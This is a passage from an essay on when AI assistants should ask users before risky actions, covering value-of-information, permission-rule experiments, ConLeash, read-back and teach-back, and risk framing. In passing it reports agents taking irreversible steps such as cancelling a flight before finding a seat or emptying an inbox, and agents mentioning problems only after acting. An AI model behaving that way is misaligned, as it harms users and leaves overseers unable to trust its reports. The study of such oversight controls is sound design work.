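A question interrupts the user, holds up the work until they reply, and may make them trust the assistant less, as Pu and colleagues point out. In the upgrade example, an answer worth 36 minutes easily justifies a two-minute interruption. It may not justify a three-hour wait if the user is in a meeting and needs the new version right afterward. If nobody needs the upgrade until next week, the same wait does almost no harm.

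The experiments provide little evidence of how much questions burden the user. Dong and colleagues chose the penalty for asking a question and applied the same penalty to each one, which they describe as a simplification. The twentieth question of the day is probably more of a burden than the first, because it also makes the user less likely to read the twenty-first. If an assistant asked a one-minute question before each of 50 actions with a 0.5% chance of failure, it would take up 50 minutes of the user's time, and on the figures in the table, the answers would not change what it did.

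Asking at the right moment can make a question less disruptive. Horvitz found that people wanted more time with longer messages before accepting help, so LookOut waited longer to offer help with those messages. If the user ignored an offer, LookOut withdrew it. A coding assistant could similarly save its question for a pause and meanwhile do work that doesn't depend on the answer. But it shouldn't wait so long that the answer comes too late to use, as happened with the goals in the timing experiment.

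One answer may also inform several decisions. If the user confirms that the database has a backup, the assistant can use that fact for later upgrades while it remains true, so the question could be worth asking even if the first upgrade alone would not justify it.

### Steps that make a question unnecessary

The assistant can sometimes remove the disagreement between readings without asking the user. Suppose it can make its own copy of the database, so that no failure would take more than 20 hours to repair. At a 4% chance of failure, it should then go ahead with the upgrade, for an average gain of 1.12 hours. Asking would gain only 1.01 hours on average, even before counting the user's time, because a user who answered "200 hours" would have had to give up the upgrade. The only extra time the assistant needs is to make the copy and check that it works.

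A trial run can also make the question unnecessary by lowering the probability of failure. Suppose a test on a copy of the program catches nine in ten failures and never rejects a good upgrade. If an upgrade with a 4% chance of failing passes the test, its chance of failing drops to about 0.4%. At that level, the assistant should go ahead whether a repair would take 20 hours or 200.

When neither is possible, the assistant can do less. When LookOut couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it showed the user the whole week instead of guessing. Microsoft's guideline *Scope services when in doubt* similarly recommends asking or scaling back the service when a system is unsure of the user's goal. For the upgrade, the assistant could prepare the new version in a separate copy and leave the working program untouched until the user is ready to switch.

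A first step that looks harmless can still be hard to reverse. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe agents asked to cancel a user's flight and book a window seat on the next one. The agents cancelled first, then found no suitable seat, which left the user with no flight. Checking for a seat before cancelling would have avoided the problem without a question.

The assistant should also tell the user what it did, even when they can undo it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) found that agents were more likely to go ahead when an action was reversible, but rarely told the user about the uncertainty. If the trash keeps a deleted file for only 30 days, a user who doesn't hear about the deletion may find out too late to restore it.

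### When to ask whatever the calculation says

The value-of-information calculation can give the wrong answer if the assistant has overlooked a possible loss. At a 0.5% chance of failure, asking about the database was worth nothing. But if there were also a 1% chance that a failure would lose 2,000 hours, an answer that could rule this out would be worth about 5 minutes. An assistant that hadn't thought of this possibility would see no reason to ask. The user can correct such an oversight later if the action is reversible, but not if the assistant has deleted the only copy of something. This is a good reason to ask before any serious and irreversible step, even when the assistant calculates that it should go ahead.

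A second argument is that asking permission does more than gather information. It also lets the user make the decision, which they may reasonably want to do even when the assistant can predict their answer. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that a user would let it delete an old archive. The calculation gives the question little value because the answer would tell the assistant very little, but the assistant still doesn't have the user's consent until the user gives it. Pochampally similarly treats permission as a reason to ask even when every fact is known.

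High stakes alone may not explain when people want an assistant to check with them. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using the agent OpenClaw, the demand for confirmation was strongest for a task that was harder to reverse and more visible to other people than the one the researchers considered highest in stakes. The two tasks also differed in other ways, so the study can't show which difference mattered.

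The calculation counts only the user's hours, so it leaves out any loss that falls on other people. If an upgrade saves the user 2 hours but would take ten colleagues 20 hours each to recover from, the break-even threshold is about 1%, compared with 9% if only one person lost 20 hours. Asking the user helps establish who depends on the program, but the user's agreement doesn't mean the colleagues accept the risk. The assistant may need to ask whoever is responsible for the shared program, or take a step that protects everyone, such as scheduling the upgrade for a time when nobody is using the program.

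A practical rule would have the assistant ask before actions whose harm would be both serious and hard to repair, such as deleting data that has no backup, and before actions that could substantially harm people who haven't agreed to the risk. A rule to ask before every irreversible action would be unworkable if taken too literally, since nobody can unsend most messages or recover the minutes a computer spends on a task.

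Designers probably shouldn't leave the decision to ask to a model's judgement in the moment. All ten models in *DelegationBench* stopped to ask less often when they carried out a task themselves than when they judged an action someone else proposed, and for one of them the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Some agents mention a problem only after they have acted. In a test from *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, an agent running on Qwen3.5-27B made irreversible cancellations although a second record also matched the request. In 63% of these runs, the agent mentioned the other match in its final message.

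Explicit rules worked much better. When Pochampally gave three of the models a written policy that determined the right decision, they followed it with 97% to 100% accuracy. A designer could therefore expect more reliable behaviour from "ask before deleting anything that has no backup" than from "ask when the risk seems too high". Those tests were simpler than a long working session, so a separate program should still block the most serious actions until the user has answered.

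## Trials of standing rules and of reading an interpretation back

Models follow explicit rules well, so a user could write some before the work starts instead of answering questions as they come up. Or the assistant could state how it interprets "some risk is fine" and let the user correct it. Researchers have tried the first approach with real people. Aviation and medicine have long used the second, but nobody seems to have tested it on statements of risk acceptance.

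### Rules that people write in advance

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports an experiment that Ting Yan ran in August 2026 with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant that tried to take 18 actions during the same scripted day of emails, travel plans and errands. Eleven were necessary for what the participant had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the request: phoning the airport, buying $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, announcing the trip publicly, reading the participant's bank transactions, and reading their private messages.

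Participants used one of three permission designs. One group approved or refused every action themselves. A second had an AI reviewer, which allowed 8 of the 18 actions and passed the other 10, including all 7 overreaching ones, to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

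| | Approving each action | AI reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching actions that ran, per person | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Permission requests, per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval and 14.5 points less than the AI reviewer. The second difference was no longer reliable once Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. Nineteen of the 35 rule-writers joined in a later round without random assignment. Excluding them widened the gaps to 25 and 19 points but left only 16 rule-writers. Most of the necessary actions went ahead under all three designs.

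#### Why the rules settled so little

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. An "ask" rule postpones the decision, so participants had to decide on most of the overreaching actions one at a time, and they approved two-thirds of those. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 by hand, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

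People who wrote rules also approved more of what they saw. They agreed to 67% of the overreaching requests that reached them, compared with 40% among people asked to approve every action and 46% among those with the AI reviewer. Part of that gap could come from the "never" rules, which removed some requests that cautious participants would have refused. But that can't be the whole explanation, because 60% of all overreaching actions in this group ran, even with the blocked ones included in the total. The experiment doesn't show what else contributed, though people who had just set up rules may have trusted that anything still reaching them was reasonable.

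Some of these approvals may have been what the participant wanted. "Overreaching" here means only that the task didn't call for the action, and 88% of the people who approved every action were happy for the assistant to phone the airport. Other approvals contradicted answers participants had given minutes earlier, before the simulated day, to questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, a rule-writer who had answered "never" later met a matching request, and in 24 of these they approved it.

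The categories were also too broad for many people to commit to. One early question asked about paying a small fee that a task required, and another asked about buying an optional extra that the user hadn't requested. Someone could sensibly allow the first and forbid the second, but a single rule had to cover all spending. Participants gave different answers to the two examples in 66 cases, and 53 of these became "ask" rules. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions but also 11 necessary ones.

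Breadth doesn't explain the choices about private information, though. Both actions in that category were overreaching, so "never" would have blocked them at no loss, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They didn't know which actions would come up that day, and keeping the decision open may have seemed careful. It gave them no extra protection, and they felt no less in control than the other two groups.

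Yan suggests that an interface should show users examples of what "ask" will send back to them, and use their repeated decisions to propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one person. A short countdown could replace the question for actions that users can reverse.

A firm rule also works only if the software correctly identifies the actions the rule covers. The experiment avoided this problem by assigning every action to a category beforehand. In a separate test, a program used a language model to sort 120 real tools into categories, and a "never" rule would have failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered.

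None of these rules mentions probability. "Never delete" bans deletion whatever the chance of harm, and "ask" leaves the user's decision threshold as open as "some risk is fine" does. The experiment is therefore evidence about whether people will commit to rules in advance, but not about whether they can state a risk tolerance. It also covered only one short imaginary day, with no real money or messages at stake.

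### Approvals with limits

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and attaches a boundary to each approval. If an agent wanted to search a folder for prices, many assistants would offer to allow the search tool once or always, and "always" would later cover a search of the user's whole home directory. ConLeash instead offers choices such as "this file only" or "anywhere in the sales folder". It then allows searches inside the chosen boundary without asking the user, and asks again before a search outside it.

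The researchers replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers, in which they had identified 291 actions that went beyond an earlier approval. ConLeash caught 278 of these, while an "always allow" setting caught none. Claude Code's auto mode stopped only 6, but it is designed to detect dangerous actions rather than actions outside an earlier approval. The researchers used ConLeash's definition of a boundary to identify the 291 actions, so the test favoured their system, and many of the actions may have been harmless.

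Sixteen people then compared ConLeash with ordinary permission buttons. They chose a lasting permission in 46% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13% with the ordinary buttons. These participants were more willing to decide in advance than Yan's were, possibly because each choice was narrow and concerned a request already in front of them. They already used AI agents, and Li and colleagues did not measure how much unwanted activity the participants allowed, so the two experiments don't show which design protects people better.

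Participants could also type limits in their own words, such as "never send the w2 file to others" (a W-2 is an American tax form). A language model translated each limit into a formal rule, which ConLeash then enforced whatever the user had approved elsewhere. This worked for 45 of 48 limits. The other three, written by two people, were too vague to translate. For example, "don't touch my photos" might forbid deleting the photos, editing them, or even opening them to make a backup.

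"Some risk is fine" would be even harder, because it names neither a thing to protect nor an action to avoid, and ConLeash's rules can't include a probability. They cover what an agent may read, where it may send things, how sensitive the data is and what the action does. ConLeash also couldn't handle some definite limits, including "allow for today" and a ban on inviting people from outside the company to meetings.

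ConLeash tests each translated rule before accepting it. A separate call to the model writes test cases, such as an attempt to change the main version of a program, along with the result the user would expect. If the rule gives a different result, the system rewrites the rule. An assistant could show the user a few such cases when it reads an interpretation back, since a wrong answer in a concrete case may be easier to spot than a flaw in a general rule.

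### Reading a message back

When an air traffic controller gives an instruction, the pilot repeats it and the controller listens for mistakes. In *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic*, Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017) examined ten hours of routine radio traffic containing 1,169 instructions and clearances. Pilots repeated nine of them (0.77%) incorrectly. Eight errors were wrong radio frequencies and one was a wrong altitude. Controllers corrected seven of the nine and missed two. A similar analysis from 1993 found an error rate of 0.76%.

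Hospitals have adopted the method for urgent laboratory results. *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* describes a trial at three health care organizations, where whoever took the call had to repeat the result. The laboratories detected 29 errors in 822 calls, about one in 28. Neither study compared outcomes with and without the practice, but the listener might have acted on each error if no one had corrected it.

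An assistant that restates its user's instruction is like a pilot reading an altitude back to a controller. The controller knows which altitude they meant and can spot a mistake, but a user who says "some risk is fine" may have no exact limit in mind to compare with the assistant's version. In that case, the assistant is proposing a meaning as well as checking one, and the user may accept it only because they have nothing better.

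A correct read-back also doesn't guarantee correct action. *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations* describes how a controller told the pilot of a small Cessna to climb at once to 4,000 feet. The pilot confirmed the altitude and said the plane was climbing, but it was descending, and it hit a mountain. An assistant could likewise restate a user's limit correctly and lose track of it an hour later, as the agent that emptied Summer Yue's inbox apparently did.

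#### When the listener is the patient

Doctors and nurses use a related method called *teach-back* to check whether a patient has understood them. The patient explains in their own words what they were told, the clinician clears up any misunderstanding, and they repeat this until the patient has it right. The equivalent for an assistant would be to describe the risk of an upgrade and have the user say what they stand to lose.

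Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues (2020), in *Teach-back*, reviewed 20 studies and judged the method effective in 19, but rated only four of the studies as strong. In one emergency department, patients remembered 82% of their discharge instructions with teach-back and 70% without it. In a study of people with diabetes, teach-back improved recall immediately afterwards but not two weeks later.

The more rigorous evidence is less impressive. In *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010), researchers randomly assigned 575 patients awaiting surgery to the usual computer-based consent process, with or without a step in which they repeated what they had heard. Patients who repeated it scored 71.4% on a comprehension test, compared with 68.2% for the others. The extra step took 2.6 minutes, and ratings of the quality of decision making were similar in both groups.

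*Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) is a review of nine randomized trials with 1,299 participants. The clearest benefit was that parents measured their children's medicine more accurately. Most of the programmes combined teach-back with other help, such as pictures or a marked syringe, so it's unclear how much teach-back itself contributed.

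Dosing is a favourable case for teach-back because there is one right answer and the parent has to act on it soon. A user deciding whether to accept a 4% chance of a long repair has no right answer to repeat. Teach-back can show that users know what they might lose, but they can still agree to a risk they will regret.

### Showing a risk as outcomes

An assistant also has to choose a form for its read-back. "A 4% risk of failure" is precise but doesn't describe what failure would be like. Researchers have tried describing risks as counts of cases, letting people sample possible results, and having people arrange the results they want.

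Counts are especially useful when the user has to combine several facts, such as a 4% chance of failure and a trial run that catches nine in ten failures. With *natural frequencies*, the assistant follows an imagined group of cases through each step. Of 1,000 upgrades, 40 would fail, and the trial run would catch 36 of those, leaving 4 failures among the 964 that passed.

#### Simulated experience

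Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013), in *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays*, compared ways of explaining an investment's risk: numbers, a graph, random draws from the possible returns, and a "risk tool" that combined them. On average, people who used the risk tool put more of their money into the risky fund. They chose how many returns to draw, about 14 on average, before the tool filled in the rest of the graph.

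Small samples can badly misrepresent the risk of a rare failure. If an upgrade has a 4% chance of failing, a user who watched 14 simulated upgrades would see no failures 56% of the time, and might accept the risk as a result.

In *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience*, Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2015) had every participant draw 130 simulated returns. In their main experiment, 105 students in Zurich chose among five investments, from a guaranteed 3.6% return to an unprotected stock index. They chose once after reading a description that included counts, such as how the index had done in 90 out of 100 cases, and again after the simulation. Although the simulation drew on the returns that the description had already covered, 51% of the students changed their choice, about 35% to a riskier investment and 16% to a safer one.

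The students' understanding of the risks improved, and on average they did not regret their bolder choices afterwards, so the simulation may well have corrected an exaggerated fear of loss. But they were investing about $25 of the researchers' money, and a user with a 2,000-hour database at risk might react differently. Even 130 draws would not include a one-in-a-thousand loss 88% of the time, so an assistant that used simulated experience would still have to describe any rare disaster separately.

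#### Building a distribution

Daniel Goldstein, Eric Johnson and William Sharpe (2008) had people start from the results they wanted. In their "distribution builder", a person planning for retirement places 100 markers on a board whose rows stand for different levels of income. Each marker is equally likely to come true. The program calculates the cost of the whole arrangement and accepts it only if it fits the person's budget, so someone who wants to raise the worst outcomes has to give up some of the best ones. The person never has to name a risk tolerance, because it can be inferred from the finished arrangement.

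Software has no market prices to set such trade-offs, so an assistant could only show users the few available arrangements of outcomes, rather than let them arrange the outcomes freely. In the table, the same trial run takes the user half an hour.

| Out of 1,000 upgrades | Time saved | Half an hour lost | About 20 hours lost | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade now | 960 (2 hours each) | 0 | 40 | 1.12 hours gained |
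| Try it on a copy first | 960 (1.5 hours each) | 36 | 4 | 1.34 hours gained |
| Leave the library alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | No change |

A user who chose the first row would reveal a good deal about their attitude to risk without stating a percentage. They would also learn that a safer version of the upgrade existed, which they wouldn't find out from being asked about their tolerance.

### A read-back for the upgrade

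Suppose the assistant thinks the upgrade has about a 4% chance of failing, and the user has said only that some risk is fine. It could write:

> "I take 'some risk is fine' to mean that you accept some chance that this upgrade breaks the program, which would take you about 20 hours to repair. I'd guess that about 4 in 100 upgrades like this one fail, though it could be 2 or 8. The rest save you about 2 hours. I've copied the database, so I can restore your data, but I can't recover the time you'd spend on repairs. I'll treat your permission as covering only today's upgrade of this library. I'll stop and ask if a test fails, if anything outside this project would change, or if the risk looks closer to 1 in 10. Should I upgrade now, try it on a copy first, or leave it alone?"

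By contrast, "I'll assume moderate risk" replaces one vague phrase with another. A user who would stop at 1% and one who would stop at 15% could both agree to it without finding out that the assistant had misunderstood them. As the investment systems showed, designers can attach very different numbers to such a label.

The longer version gives the user several things to correct. A user worried about their data will learn that it has a backup. If colleagues also use the program, the user can point out that 20 hours is too low. A user who meant the permission to last all week can say so, and one who finds 4 in 100 alarming can choose the trial run. The limit of 1 in 10 is still the assistant's suggestion, but the user can now see and change it.

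The read-back is over a hundred words long, too long to repeat before every action. It makes sense at the start of a task or when the possible loss changes, and only if the user's answer could change what the assistant does.

#### Agreeing without reading

A read-back is one more message that a busy user can approve without reading carefully. Thirteen of the 16 people in the ConLeash study said they used "always allow" just to get rid of permission requests, and only three said they read the requests carefully. Professional testers of Claude Code also let most planted dangerous commands through.

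The rule-writing experiment gives a more specific reason for doubt. Participants approved most of the overreaching requests that their "ask" rules sent back to them, even though the requests were in plain language and named the data, the recipient or the amount involved. Concrete wording alone is therefore not enough. However, the requests did not point out that the action went beyond what the participant had asked for, and a read-back could do that by stating its scope.

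Ending the read-back with a choice between three actions should help a little, because the user can't answer it with just "yes". For an irreversible loss, the assistant could borrow from teach-back and ask the user to type what they would lose. The surgical trial suggests that this would improve understanding modestly but take noticeable time, so it wouldn't be worth doing for an ordinary upgrade.

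Researchers could measure how many users read the read-back by planting a mistake in it and recording the share who object. For example, a user might ask for one upgrade and get a read-back that covers every library in the project. Comparing the share who object to a long read-back, a short one and "I'll assume moderate risk" would show whether the extra detail helps users catch mistakes.

#### Wording that steers the answer

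The way a risk is described can change whether people accept it. The Zurich students had the relevant facts before their first decision, but half of them changed their minds when they saw the same risk presented in another form. Users would probably approve an upgrade more often if the assistant wrote "96 in 100 upgrades like this go smoothly" than if it wrote "4 in 100 end in a 20-hour repair", so the model read-back gives both figures. It also avoids words such as "only" and "serious", which could sway the user's judgment of the number.

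The order of the information could also matter, because the model read-back gives an estimate before the user has named a limit. A user who sees "4 in 100" may settle on a limit just above it, much as mock jurors' thresholds moved with the evidence. This hardly matters for a small upgrade, but when the stakes are high, the assistant should first ask what chance of failure the user would accept, then include the answer in the read-back.

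A company that builds assistants also has a reason to want users to approve read-backs, because an assistant that keeps stopping seems less useful. It could test several versions of a read-back and keep the one users approved most often. A better measure would be how often users later said the assistant had done what they meant.

#### Numbers that look more exact than they are

The "4 in 100" is the assistant's guess, and models are often far too confident. If the true chance of failure were 15%, the user would be agreeing to a gamble that loses 1.3 hours on average while believing it gains 1.1. They couldn't correct the guess, because they know less about the upgrade than the assistant does. Similarly, a pilot can accurately repeat a controller's wrong altitude without either of them noticing the error.

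Leaving the number out would be worse, because the user would then supply their own. Giving a range is more honest, and it shows when precision is unnecessary. The upgrade still saves time on average at any failure rate from 2% to 8%, so a user who cares only about the average doesn't need the exact rate. A cautious user who would stop at about 5% has good reason to choose the trial run, because the true rate could be above or below their limit.

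The assistant can also say where its number came from. "Three of your last 70 upgrades failed" and "I'm guessing from the release notes" might both lead to an estimate of about 4%, but the first deserves more trust.

Two of the three stopping conditions in the model read-back don't depend on the assistant's estimate of the risk. A test either passes or fails, and another program can check whether a change would reach outside the project. If the estimate is far too low, the assistant may never notice the chance of failure approaching 1 in 10, but a failed test would still stop it.
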